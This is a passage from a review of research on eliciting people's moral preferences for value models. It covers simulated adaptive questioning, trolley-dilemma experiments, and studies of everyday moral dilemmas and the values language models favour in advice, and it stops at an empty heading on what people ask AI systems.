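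The simulation had 1,000 respondents with identical values for ten features, and each answered 20 questions. The estimates were about 18% too high for the two least important features and 11% to 13% too high for the others. The effect in money terms was modest. For example, a feature that respondents valued at $150 was estimated at $142.

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* disputes how much this bias matters. It argues that the bias appears across imagined repeats of the whole survey, but that any likelihood-based analysis, including a Bayesian one, can ignore how the questions were chosen, because the program picks each question using only earlier answers, which are already in the data. This fits the gamble simulations, where Bayesian fitting led to the right α whenever expected utility theory was true. The argument doesn't hold if the formula is wrong, though, because the likelihood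 is then wrong too. Hauser and Toubia also found that asking for choices instead of ratings can avoid the bias, so it is probably a minor concern for surveys like the kidney ones.

### Simulated moral judges

Keswani and colleagues ran the simulations closest to moral preference elicitation. Their artificial agents compare pairs of cases described by 3 to 15 features, each with a value from 1 to 10. In the basic version, an agent's weight on each feature is a random number between −1 and 1, and the agent chooses the case with the higher weighted sum. The program asks each agent 5 to 50 questions, choosing them at random, by uncertainty sampling, or by expected information gain. It fits the same kind of linear model to the answers with all three methods, so any difference in accuracy comes from the questions. Each result is an average over 50 agents.

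Both active methods beat random questions throughout when the agents were stable and noiseless and their values were weighted sums. Keswani and colleagues then violated these assumptions one at a time.

| Simulated agents | Active methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Values change, 5 features | Information gain fell back, then regained the lead, in some settings within 10 to 20 questions |
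| Values change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Both often tied or lost |
| Decision tree, few features | Both tied or lost |
| Decision tree, many features | Information gain won narrowly after 30 questions |
| Interactions between features | Both won if there were few interactions; the lead shrank as they multiplied |
| Missing features | The lead shrank as more features were missing |
| Noise in the response | Information gain won even at high noise; uncertainty sampling won only at low noise |
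| Noise in the weights | Both tied unless the noise was small |

The clearest losses came when agents' values changed. Surveys had found that people's weights shift between sessions, so the researchers made some agents change their values partway through. Some agents dropped every feature except the most important one, some began to consider features they had ignored, and some adopted entirely new random weights. The program gave old and new answers equal weight when choosing further questions, so it kept asking questions suited to values the agent no longer held. Milder changes did little harm, and active questions still made it easier to learn about agents who went from using all the features to using their top four, or the reverse.

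This kind of failure has little to do with edge cases, because it would also arise with familiar questions if a program used out-of-date answers to choose them. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding the first few answers or giving them less weight, which would help only if researchers knew roughly when people's values settle.

The misspecified agents are more relevant to distortion. Some used a shallow decision tree, which can represent rules such as giving priority to anyone over 50 regardless of exact age. Others used interactions between features, or features the program couldn't see. Active questions mostly lost their advantage here but rarely did much worse than random ones, which is a milder result than the one for gambles.

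The results may differ partly because the two studies measure error differently. Keswani and colleagues mainly count how often the predicted choice matches the respondent's, so confidence doesn't matter. In the gamble example, predictions of 72% and 89% would count as equally wrong, because both favor accepting when the true probability of accepting is 47%. Sloman and colleagues' measure penalizes the 89% prediction more. Software that only has to choose between two patients may therefore suffer less from active learning bias than software that must also judge how confident to be. The studies also differ in their models, the number of questions and the kind of misspecification, so the error measures may not explain the whole difference.

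Missing features may have done less damage in the simulation than they would in a real survey. If the simulated features varied independently, a missing one would add noise but not push the other weights in any particular direction, whereas real features are often related. Younger patients usually gain more years of life from a transplant, so if a survey left out age, a respondent who favours younger patients because they are young would seem to care about years gained. The fitted weight on years gained would then be wrong for any group of patients in which youth and years gained were less closely linked.

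Active learning coped much better with response noise than with preference noise, but the same σ means quite different amounts of noise in the two cases. Response noise adds a random amount with standard deviation σ to the difference between two scores, whereas preference noise gives the agent slightly different weights for each question. By a rough calculation, if the features take random values from 1 to 10, preference noise with σ = 1 changes the difference in scores by about 4 points, compared with 1 point for response noise. With ten features, the typical difference in scores is only about 7 points.

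Preference noise, unlike response noise, grows with the gap between the two patients' features. A program can get clearer answers under response noise by asking about very dissimilar patients, but under preference noise the wider gap also adds noise. If people's moral weights fluctuate in this way, informative questions lose one of their main advantages.

### What the test cases were

Keswani and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons. They don't specify in the paper or its appendix how they drew these, and they describe no separate distribution of ordinary cases. The test pairs probably came from the same artificial space as the questions. If so, random questions would have the same distribution as the test cases, and the study measures how many questions each method needs to predict an agent's choices between randomly generated patients.

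This involves some transfer, because active questions are closer to ties than random pairs are, but it covers only one of the four senses of "edge case". The questions and test pairs do not differ in how rare, artificial or extreme they are. A simulation of transfer to ordinary cases could keep the same design but would need test pairs with the features of real patients, including the relations between those features. This change would probably make little difference for agents whose values are weighted sums, but for agents who use trees or interactions, active questions could do better or worse than they did here.

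### From artificial respondents to recorded answers

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. The gamble study shows this for misspecification, because adaptive questions ended with higher error even though nothing else was wrong with the procedure. But the size of the effect depends largely on how far the simulated respondents depart from the model, which the researchers choose. The simulations don't measure how many interactions people use when they compare patients, or how much people's weights fluctuate, so they can't establish how large the bias is in people.

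Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, came closer by running the same adaptive method on artificial respondents and on recorded answers from real people. Their model treats each person as one of 2,058 personas. GPT-5-mini, a language model, estimated how each persona would answer 91 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as family, religion, work and politics. The program could ask up to 86 of the questions and had to predict the answers to the other five.

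For artificial respondents generated from the personas, the model was correct by construction, and adaptive questions gave the lowest error at every length short of the full survey. Real people do not match the personas exactly. For 17,692 of them, the error, measured as log loss (lower is better), was as follows:

| Questions asked | Random | Adaptive | Same designed set for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
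| 5 | 1.033 | 1.019 | 1.039 |
| 15 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.991 |
| 20 | 1.010 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| All 86 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Adaptive questions never did worse than random ones, even though the model was wrong. From 15 questions onwards, however, they did worse than a fixed set that the program had chosen in advance using the same model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive method settles too early on the wrong personas and uses its remaining questions to refine that mistake, while misleading early answers can't change the questions in a fixed set. The differences are small. At 20 questions, the log losses correspond to a typical probability for the person's actual answer of 36.4% with random questions, 36.8% with adaptive ones and 37.6% with the fixed set.

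Unlike the rules in the other simulations, this adaptive rule chose questions to predict the five target answers, not to estimate the model's parameters. This may help explain why it kept its lead over random questions. Wang and colleagues also tried making the personas' assumed answers less certain, which resembles the extra noise that removed the bias in the gamble study. With real respondents, this change made the predictions worse for both the adaptive method and the fixed set.

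## Arguments and experiments on judgments about strange cases

Simulated respondents apply the same rule to every case, however odd, but people may not. Someone who reads that a large stranger's body will stop a runaway trolley may doubt it, find it funny or treat it as a riddle, and their answer may then reveal little about how they would judge a colleague's lie. This would be concept shift. Philosophers argued about the problem long before anyone fitted value models, and psychologists have since tested parts of it.

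### The philosophical dispute

Most of the argument concerns two cases. In the lever case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. People approve of pulling the lever much more readily than of pushing the man.

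R. M. Hare gave one reason to distrust judgments about strange cases in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple principles learned in their upbringing, such as not harming the innocent. At the critical level, they work out which principles to have and what to do when principles conflict. Hare thought intuitive principles are justified by their good results in the situations people usually meet, so he saw no reason to expect them to fit situations that almost never arise. He was defending utilitarianism against critics who invent cases in which it seems to demand something monstrous.

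Hare's argument is less damaging to moral preference elicitation than it first looks. If a respondent refuses to push the man because of an everyday aversion to violence, the answer may still be a good guide to the respondent's everyday values, even if it is a poor guide to what is right on the bridge. A problem arises if the strangeness of the case makes the respondent switch to the critical level, because the answer then comes from a kind of thinking the respondent seldom uses.

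Edmund Pincoffs had a different complaint in "Quandary Ethics" (1971). He thought modern philosophers had reduced ethics to solving hard problems, whereas older writers such as Aristotle cared more about what sort of person to be. Honesty and kindness show mainly in situations that an honest or kind person does not find perplexing. A questionnaire full of quandaries would miss these situations even if people answered every question as they would in life. In statistical terms, this problem is covariate shift, and including questions about ordinary situations would address it.

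Edouard Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) identifies three features of philosophical cases that he thinks disturb judgment. The cases are unusual, they separate things that normally go together, and they mix the morally relevant facts with vivid details that shouldn't matter. For example, violence normally makes things worse, but in the footbridge case it saves lives. He concludes that judgments about such cases vary too much with who is judging and how the question is put to be reliable. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) summarises a possible explanation from James Woodward and John Allman. They suggest that reliable judgment comes from learning with corrective feedback, which people don't get for cases like runaway trolleys.

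The usual defence of artificial cases compares them to laboratory experiments. Kahane (2015) criticises trolley research in *Sidetracked by trolleys* but grants that far-fetched cases can isolate moral variables that realistic cases would entangle. For example, if age and years of life gained had a correlation of 0.95 among real patients, separating the weights people give them would take about ten times as many answers about real patients as about invented ones in whom the two vary independently.

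Isolation therefore works by separating factors that usually occur together, which is what Machery objects to. The two sides disagree about whether a factor matters as much on its own as it does alongside the factors that usually accompany it, and Kagan's argument against additivity is a reason to doubt that it does. If age and years gained almost always go together on the waiting list, a value model rarely needs to distinguish which of them matters. Isolation is most useful when the mix of cases is likely to change, or when it is most important for the model to be right about the uncommon patients whose age doesn't predict their years gained.

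### What sacrificial dilemmas measure

Psychologists usually call accepting the sacrifice a "utilitarian" answer and refusing it a "deontological" one, meaning one that follows a duty or prohibition. Kahane argues that the first label is misleading. A real utilitarian would sacrifice fifty people to save fifty-one and would consider this a duty. He expects almost no respondents to agree, and he notes that many who accept a sacrifice consider it only permissible. Ordinary morality already includes a duty to prevent serious harm and lets that duty outweigh other rules in an emergency. On this view, people who pull the lever and people who refuse are both weighing two commonplace considerations.

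*Sidetracked by trolleys* reports no experiment of its own, but Kahane supports its argument with a separate study that he ran with colleagues. If accepting sacrifices reflected a general concern for the greater good, people who accept them should also be more willing to give money to people in poor countries, or less inclined to put their compatriots first. The study consistently found either no relation or a negative one between accepting sacrifices and these signs of concern for the greater good.

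This matters for a value model that has one weight for the number of people helped. If researchers estimate that weight from trolley problems, the model will also apply it to charitable giving, although respondents may treat numbers differently when the cost is their own money. The model would then be misspecified, since the respondents' standards may not have changed between the two questionnaires. Kahane lists as an open question whether moral rules have fixed weights or whether people weigh them differently in different contexts.

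His paper also describes a manual version of uncertainty sampling. Some researchers recommend keeping only "high-conflict" dilemmas, on which respondents disagree. This rule excludes the transplant case, in which someone kills one person and uses the organs to save five, because nearly everybody rejects the killing. Kahane objects that the transplant case is an especially clear test of whether people put total welfare first. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (Körner and Deutsch, 2022), German respondents rated the appropriateness of pulling the lever at 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7 and that of the transplant at 1.55, although both kill one to save five. A model trained only on cases like the lever would treat one death and five rescues as roughly balanced, and would predict far too high a rating for the transplant.

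### The lever case as a game show

Gold and colleagues moved the lever case to a television studio to test whether judgments about trolleys still hold in a different setting. Peter is in the audience of a game show when a rolling ball threatens to knock out five contestants, each of whom would lose £200,000. He can press a button to divert the ball, but it will then knock out one other contestant, who has won the same amount. In other versions, the prizes were £10, or Peter was a contestant whose own winnings were safe. Two more versions used the train, with Peter as a passer-by or a passenger. The team gave each of 1,215 respondents one of the six versions.

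Respondents found the game shows more believable than the train, rating them 4.18 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.16 for the train. The effect of Peter's role also reversed between the two settings. In the train version, more respondents said he should act if he was a passenger than if he was passing by. In the £200,000 game show, more said he should act if he was in the audience than if he was a contestant. The £10 version showed the same pattern as the £200,000 one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.066). The effects are small. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between roles was at most about 15 percentage points for the train and 12 for the £200,000 game show. The reversal is still well supported, with p < 0.001 in the ratings of how right it would be to act, so no single weight on "being involved in the situation" could fit both settings.

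Gold and colleagues suggest that the settings differ in who seems to have a right to intervene. The wording of the scenarios supports this, since the audience member's button lights up to show that a computer has selected him to take part, which looks much like permission. A game show also has organisers who may share the blame, while nobody is obviously at fault for a brake failure. The researchers doubt that replacing death with a loss of money caused the reversal, because earlier studies made that change and still found the standard trolley results. But the results they cite are for the lever and footbridge cases and don't compare passengers with passers-by, so money remains a possible cause.

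They then staged the £10 version. In a laboratory quiz, 202 people took part as players or as audience. Once six players had each earned £10, the quiz stopped, and the experimenter announced that five of them would lose the money unless someone pressed a button, in which case only one other player would lose it. Some participants made this choice, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision. Others rated whether a player, or an audience member, should press the button. Of the 91 raters who leaned one way or the other, 67% of those judging a player favoured pressing it, compared with 47% of those judging an audience member (p = 0.046).

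The effect of role was again in the direction it had in the train version. On its own, a result from 91 people with a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. The contrast with the imagined £10 show is stronger evidence, because that result tended in the opposite direction. By a rough calculation, a difference this large between the two would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Some of the difference may still come from the change from yes-or-no answers to a nine-point scale.

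The believable game show predicted the real quiz worse than the outlandish train did, which is awkward for advocates of realism. Gold and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because imagined deaths and real losses both provoke emotion, while imagined losses of money provoke little. A questionnaire can describe ordinary situations accurately and still leave out something that affects how people judge them.

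In the quiz, 78% of the audience members who judged a player wanted the player to press the button, but only 36% of the players who judged an audience member wanted that person to press it. The answers therefore depended on the judge's role, and they also depended on the question. Every group on average rated pressing the button as more wrong than right, yet about 77% of the people who had to decide pressed it. The raters' yes-or-no verdicts fell between these ratings and decisions. A value model fitted to answers to one of the questions "Is it right?", "Should they do it?" and "Will you do it?" may not predict answers to the others.

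### Mice, meals and electric shocks

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) is the best-known comparison of imagined and real choices. In the experiment, 192 students went one at a time into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter told them that five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the set-up and answered whether they would press the button. Of these readers, 34% said they would let the five mice be shocked, while 16% of the students in the room did so (p = 0.017).

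The paper doesn't mention random assignment to the two groups, so some of the gap may come from differences between the students. The students in the room were, on average, 55% sure that no shock would follow. Leaving out the 12 who were certain did not change the results, but many of the rest only half believed the decision was real.

The meaning of the extra button-pressing is also unclear. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticises the habit of counting "do something" as utilitarian and "do nothing" as deontological. A student facing a countdown and a button may simply be readier to act than one answering on paper. Bostyn and colleagues cite an earlier study, *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), in which participants were more willing to harm others for money in reality than in imagination. In both experiments, participants were more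 willing to harm than imagined answers suggested, but in one the reason was to spare four mice and in the other it was their own profit, so a greater concern for total welfare can't explain both results.

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether a person's answers to imagined dilemmas predict what that person will do. All the students had rated ten trolley-style dilemmas. Their approval of sacrifices in these dilemmas predicted the imagined choice about the mice (odds ratio 2.14, p = 0.03) but did not significantly predict the real choice (odds ratio 1.35, p = 0.41). The paper concludes that hypothetical dilemmas predict little about behaviour, although the same ratings did predict how much students doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

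In one of four published comments, *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. They tested the difference and found it was not significant. A rough calculation from the published figures shows why. The 95% interval for the real choice runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both no relation and a relation as strong as the one for imagined mice. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point and replied that the study had far too few participants for that test. They still thought a weaker link to real behaviour was somewhat more likely than an equal one.

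In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford noted that real-life versions of the trolley problem already existed. In one, participants could redirect a loss of donated meals from five children in a Ugandan orphanage to one child. A larger share of participants intervened in this real case than said they would in an imagined trolley case. This agrees with the result for mice, but the real and imagined cases also differed in their victims and the harm involved. Bostyn and Roets replied that taking away a benefit the experiment had created is different from inflicting pain on a creature in the same room.

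The comment by Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) bears most directly on value models. They defended hypothetical dilemmas on the grounds that few people ever face such a choice but many judge those who do. Someone who builds software to allocate kidneys wants to know which decisions people would consider right, not how they would act themselves with 20 seconds to decide. The difference between people's responses to imagined and real mice is therefore an error only for a model meant to predict behaviour.

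*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) had 794 participants in two studies decide whether two of the researchers' confederates would receive real, painful electric shocks or a third would be shocked instead. Answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. The studies had a larger sample and a more convincing harm than the mouse study, and their results make the earlier claim that such answers have little predictive value look too strong.

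Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time. Most of those who switched said they wanted to spread the pain more evenly, because the first round had changed what fairness between the victims required. The switching resembles the inconsistency that Boerstler and colleagues found when they repeated their kidney questions, and a program given only the two choices would treat it as noise. A standard dilemma can't reveal this concern for fairness across rounds because it happens once, to people with no history, but the concern would arise constantly for software that makes thousands of decisions affecting the same population.

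Earlier questions can change people's answers to later ones. People who have just considered the footbridge case are less willing to approve of pulling the lever, while considering the lever case first has little effect on their view of the footbridge case. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that order affected the judgments of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. Because the effect is mostly in one direction, randomising the order doesn't cancel it. Suppose 80% of people approve of pulling the lever when that case comes first and 60% approve when it follows the footbridge case. Random ordering gives 70%, which is ten points below the approval rate among people who haven't just considered the footbridge case. An adaptive program can't randomise freely, because it chooses each question based on earlier answers.

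### Realistic settings and believable outcomes

A case can be strange because its setting is unfamiliar or because its stipulated outcome is hard to believe. Körner and Deutsch tried to reduce both kinds of strangeness by writing 38 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, the head of the French agency for biomedicine must decide in 2007 whether test hospitals may use a new criterion of death. The criterion would make many more organs usable, but a few patients whom doctors might have revived would die. In the study, 545 people in Germany and 244 in the United States rated these dilemmas alongside standard trolley-type dilemmas.

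The German respondents rated the historical dilemmas as more typical of real life (5.03 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale) and less absurd (3.15 against 4.73). Both differences were large, at 1.31 and 1.43 standard deviations of the within-person differences. The American differences were about half that size. Americans also found the historical dilemmas easier to take seriously. This is an advantage because, in earlier research that Körner and Deutsch cite, about a third of participants found the trolley problem amusing and about two thirds found the footbridge problem amusing.

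Approval differed much less between types of dilemma than ratings of realism did. In Germany, average approval of the proposed action was 3.54 for trolley-type dilemmas and 3.99 for historical dilemmas about killing. In the United States, the averages were 4.15 and 4.68. Across all five types of dilemma, the differences in approval were not significant in either country. Actions in dilemmas with more plausible outcomes received more approval, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.63. Körner and Deutsch take this as a sign that realism makes people more utilitarian. But in 12 of the 38 historical dilemmas the proposed action followed a moral rule, so the correlations may reflect a greater willingness to act. The dilemmas also differ in many ways besides plausibility.

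Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, separated the two kinds of strangeness by changing one scenario at a time. In their first experiment, 140 French adults imagined running a hospital in January 2021 and decided whether to take a life-saving supply from one patient to save five. Half read about oxygen and a new coronavirus, and half about antibiotics and contaminated water. The Covid-19 version scored higher on every measure of realism (5.30 out of 6 for plausibility, for example, against 4.40), but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

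The second experiment, with 320 students, repeated this comparison and also varied how believable it was that the sacrifice would work. In the believable versions, the five were certain to survive, and the text explained why no alternative was feasible. Realism again made no detectable difference, but believability raised the average answer from 3.53 to 3.91 on a six-point scale, or by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect appeared only when students were asked whether they *would* take the oxygen or antibiotics. Ratings of whether doing so was appropriate did not change significantly.

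The results on realism suggest that replacing one plausible hospital crisis with another makes little difference, but they are weaker evidence that the same holds for cases respondents find ridiculous. Even the less realistic version was a medical emergency, very different from the footbridge case. Respondents read it during a pandemic and rated it well above the middle of the realism scale. The first experiment was also too small to reliably detect a difference below about half a standard deviation, and the second was too small to detect one below about 0.3 standard deviations.

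Disbelief could mislead a value model. For example, a hypothetical respondent accepts a harm if she expects it to prevent at least three times as much harm. In the footbridge case, she thinks there is only a 40% chance that the man's body will stop the trolley, so she expects to save two lives and refuses. The researchers record one death, five lives saved and a refusal, and the model infers that she demands more than five lives for one. It will then wrongly predict a refusal when software offers her a believable trade of four for one. Her values are the same in both cases, but the model is wrong because the researchers recorded five lives saved instead of the two she expected.

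A fairly easy remedy for this form of concept shift is to ask respondents how likely they think the stated outcome is and give the model their answers. Carron and colleagues' second experiment suggests that this would help predict choices, because respondents' confidence in the outcome predicted what they would do (p < 0.001), while their ratings of the setting's realism did not. A later experiment with 334 students, reported in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (Carron, Brigaud and colleagues, 2024), compared bare questions about three dilemmas with the same questions asked after a full story. The story made people more willing to carry out the sacrifice, partly because the plan seemed more plausible, but again did not change their moral judgments. A value model that predicts judgments may therefore be less affected by this problem than one that predicts choices.

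### The case for extraordinary situations

Körner and Deutsch want dilemmas to be realistic but not mundane. Their historical cases include cannibalism on a lifeboat, the separation of conjoined twins and a hostage crisis. All of these are rare and most have extreme stakes, but none is artificial. Körner and Deutsch give two reasons for preferring such situations when the aim is to study a conflict between a moral rule and a better outcome.

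Everyday losses can be made good, but a death cannot. Respondents tend to assume that life will somehow compensate a good person who suffers a misfortune, and a respondent who thinks this about a lost £10 no longer sees a serious conflict. Most ordinary decisions also have many options and unclear results, so people can look for a plan that breaks no rule and still turns out well. No such plan exists for conjoined twins who will both die without an operation that is sure to kill one of them. If the outcome were uncertain, respondents might gamble on saving both, and their answers would then reflect their optimism about surgery as well as their values.

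This is a good argument for research into how people resolve such conflicts. It also applies to value models for software used in irreversible choices between lives, such as organ allocation, where questions about small recoverable losses would be unrepresentative. But for a system used mostly in ordinary cases, the conditions that make a dilemma clean are a drawback. People deal with many everyday conflicts by making amends later, looking for a third option or betting on the likelier outcome. If every question rules these out, the answers give the model no evidence of how much they matter.

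Alfeo, Taurisano and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in real and sacrificial contexts*, offer a more limited defense of sacrificial dilemmas. They hold that the dilemmas are useful more for the contrasts between cases, such as why people approve of pulling the lever but reject pushing someone off the footbridge, than for predicting what anyone will do. These contrasts can show someone designing a value model which features it needs. For instance, comparing the lever and transplant cases shows that counting lives is not enough. But contrasts between strange cases don't settle how much weight each feature should get in ordinary ones.

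### Concept shift, noise or no difference

These experiments compare cases that a simple value model would record in the same way, so a systematic difference in average answers is concept shift. If answers to the strange cases are only less consistent, they add noise, which collecting more answers can offset.

| Comparison | Result | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Train and game show | Effect of the agent's role reversed | Concept shift |
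| Imagined and real quiz | Effect of role on "should" reversed again | Probably concept shift, from a small sample |
| Imagined and real mice | More people acted when the choice seemed real | Concept shift for behaviour; moral judgments not compared |
| Trolley ratings as predictors of imagined and real mouse choices | Weaker for the real choice, but not significantly | Could be noise, chance or concept shift |
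| First and second round of shocks | A third switched, mostly for fairness | Concept shift if the model ignores history |
| Lever case alone and after the footbridge | Less approval after the footbridge | Concept shift |
| Believable and unbelievable sacrifice | Choices changed; judgments did not | Concept shift for choices; no difference detected for judgments |
| Covid-19 and contaminated water | No significant change | No difference detected |

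None of the results clearly shows noise alone. To identify noise, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same strange and ordinary cases several times, as Boerstler and colleagues did with kidney patients, and check whether their answers to the strange cases varied more, which none of these experiments did.

Some cases of concept shift are more serious for a value model than others. If people are more willing to act in reality than on paper, the model needs one correction that applies to every case, and a few ordinary questions would be enough to estimate it. The reversal between the train and the game show is worse, because a model trained on one setting would get the direction of an effect wrong in the other. Most of the shifts have an identifiable cause, such as disbelief, an earlier question or an unrecorded right to intervene. Researchers who know the cause can record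 it as a feature, which turns the problem into misspecification that a richer model can solve.

Nearly all the comparisons are between one emergency and another. The realistic versions involve scarce oxygen, electric shocks or the sudden loss of prize money, so they test whether strangeness matters when the basic conflict is still between harming one and harming several. Alfeo and colleagues included a different kind of scenario in their pilot study of 40 older adults, half of whom had mild cognitive impairment. In it, you are about to board an underground train that runs every 15 minutes when an old man beside you drops his bag of groceries. The conflict here is between helping someone and your own convenience, and you could not learn how much weight a person gives to a 15-minute wait from any number of their answers about trolleys.

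## Observation: the moral situations people and AI systems ordinarily meet

The dropped groceries case is closer to everyday life than the runaway trolley, but researchers made up both. Estimating the target distribution requires real cases, which researchers have looked for in people's reports of their day, online forum posts and records of conversations with AI systems.

### What happens in a day, and what people worry about afterwards

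*Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) is the nearest thing to a random sample of moral life. It surveyed 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada by smartphone, at five random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. each day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of the 13,240 reports, 28.9% mentioned one, which suggests that people encounter such acts in three or four of those twelve hours. Good acts were slightly more common than bad ones (15.3% of reports against 13.6%).

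About half of the events (50.6%) concerned care or harm. Fairness accounted for 13.9% and honesty for 12.8%, while authority, sanctity, loyalty, self-discipline and liberty each made up between 3% and 6%. Excluding events participants had only heard about, 64.3% happened in public places and 23.4% in participants' own homes.

There may have been few dilemmas among these events. The participants had already classed each act as moral or immoral, and the questions didn't cover whether the choice had been difficult. Someone who carries a stranger's suitcase upstairs can report a moral act without having deliberated about it. People also make moral choices without noticing them. A person who walks past an unattended bag and leaves it alone has respected someone's property, but would be unlikely to mention it an hour later. The reports therefore probably understate how often people face situations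 where the right act is obvious.

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, studied situations that people found harder. They collected 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. The researchers read several hundred posts and drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma. They had 1,227 participants label 5,090 posts by type, then trained a language model on those labels to label the rest. A post could belong to several types.

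The most common type was doing something the other person in a relationship disapproves of (44.2% of posts). The next most common were possible overreactions (35.7%), failing to do what the other person wanted (24.0%), unintended harm (22.9%) and rudeness (21.2%). Broken promises appeared in 9.0% of posts. Typical questions were how to split the rent and whether it is wrong to expect a girlfriend to lint-roll one's jacket. About 80% of posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as one with a mother, boyfriend or manager.

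People post when they are in doubt, so the forum resembles uncertainty sampling, with the posters choosing the questions. But readers often don't share the doubt. On average, 31% of verdicts went against the poster, and only 23.6% did when the poster had failed to do what someone wanted. We can't tell from these averages how many cases were nearly tied. The 31% could mean that every post split readers 31% to 69%, in which case each verdict would carry about 0.9 bits of information, or that readers unanimously condemned 31% of posters and unanimously cleared the rest, in which case another verdict on any of the posts would carry none. A case can be hard for the person in it and easy for everyone else, so whether it counts as an edge case depends on whose judgments the value model should predict.

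Reddit's users are unusually young, and Yudkin and colleagues left out posts with fewer than five comments. As a check, they asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types correlated at 0.73 with those on Reddit, although unintended harm was the most common type in the survey. This is good evidence that the forum's users have much the same moral worries as other Americans, but because the survey also asked about moments of doubt, it isn't evidence that such moments resemble the rest of life.

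Hofmann and colleagues' participants mostly reported events that happened in public, while the most common topic on the forum was family, at 21% of posts. Location and topic are different measures, but the contrast makes sense if people quickly forget a kindness to a stranger and keep worrying about having disappointed their mother.

### Which values conflict in requests for advice

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined which values people are torn between when they ask for advice. It used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit communities. Of these, 3,095 came from a community for advice from women, 1,760 from one about careers, 484 from one about friendship and 389 from one for advice from men. An earlier research team had reduced each post to a description, two options, and the costs and benefits of each. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, name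 the main value behind each option in one to four words. For someone deciding between moving to a city and staying in a small town, for example, the values were fulfilment and stability. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels, and both accepted 92% of them.

This gave 2,288 distinct values. The team grouped them by similarity of meaning, first into 175 clusters, then 33, and finally four: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. At the level of 33 values, the most common conflicts were as follows:

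| Community | Five most common conflicts, in order |
|---|---|
| Women's advice | Security–respect, security–connection, security–commitment, security–stability, connection–respect |
| Men's advice | Security–respect, security–connection, security–growth, security–commitment, security–self-actualization |
| Friendship | Security–connection, security–respect, security–commitment, harmony–security, harmony–respect |
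| Careers | Stability–growth, security–self-actualization, stability–self-actualization, stability–advancement, security–growth |

The women's, men's and friendship communities are similar because most of their posts are about managing relationships. The women's community also had the widest variety of conflicts, which its larger number of posts does not fully explain. Everyday dilemmas do not form a single distribution even within one website, so a value model fitted to the career posts would learn a good deal about stability and growth but little about commitment.

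Chen and colleagues then gave the dilemmas to three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and had each model pick one option without explanation. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged. To score each value, they calculated how often a model chose it over each of the other three and averaged the three percentages. They call this average the winning rate, and 50% is neutral.

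Connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models (p < 0.001 against each of the other values). Growth scored higher than both connection and security, but not significantly higher than achievement. The gap between growth and connection was significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and community, all except DeepSeek on men's advice (p = 0.10). All three models favoured security more, and growth less, in women's advice than in career advice. Chen and colleagues worry that such advice, given to very many people, could gradually shift their decisions away from caring for others.

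The pattern is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the models generally give connection little weight. People seldom ask a forum whether to keep a friend who treats them well. If the friendships in these posts are mostly bad ones, an adviser who valued friendship highly would still often recommend leaving. Inferring a general weight on connection from such posts would be an example of the distortion that edge cases may cause. Chen and colleagues also report no human choices on the same dilemmas, so we can't tell from the winning rates whether people would have chosen differently. They acknowledge that giving each option only one value label is a simplification, since an option may serve several values.

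The winning rate also counts every rival value equally, regardless of how often it conflicts with the value being measured. In a hypothetical example, a model chooses connection in 60% of 1,000 conflicts with security, but in only 30% of 100 conflicts with growth and 30% of 100 with achievement. Connection's winning rate is then 40%, which looks like a bias against it, although the model chose connection in 55% of all the dilemmas.

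### What people ask AI systems

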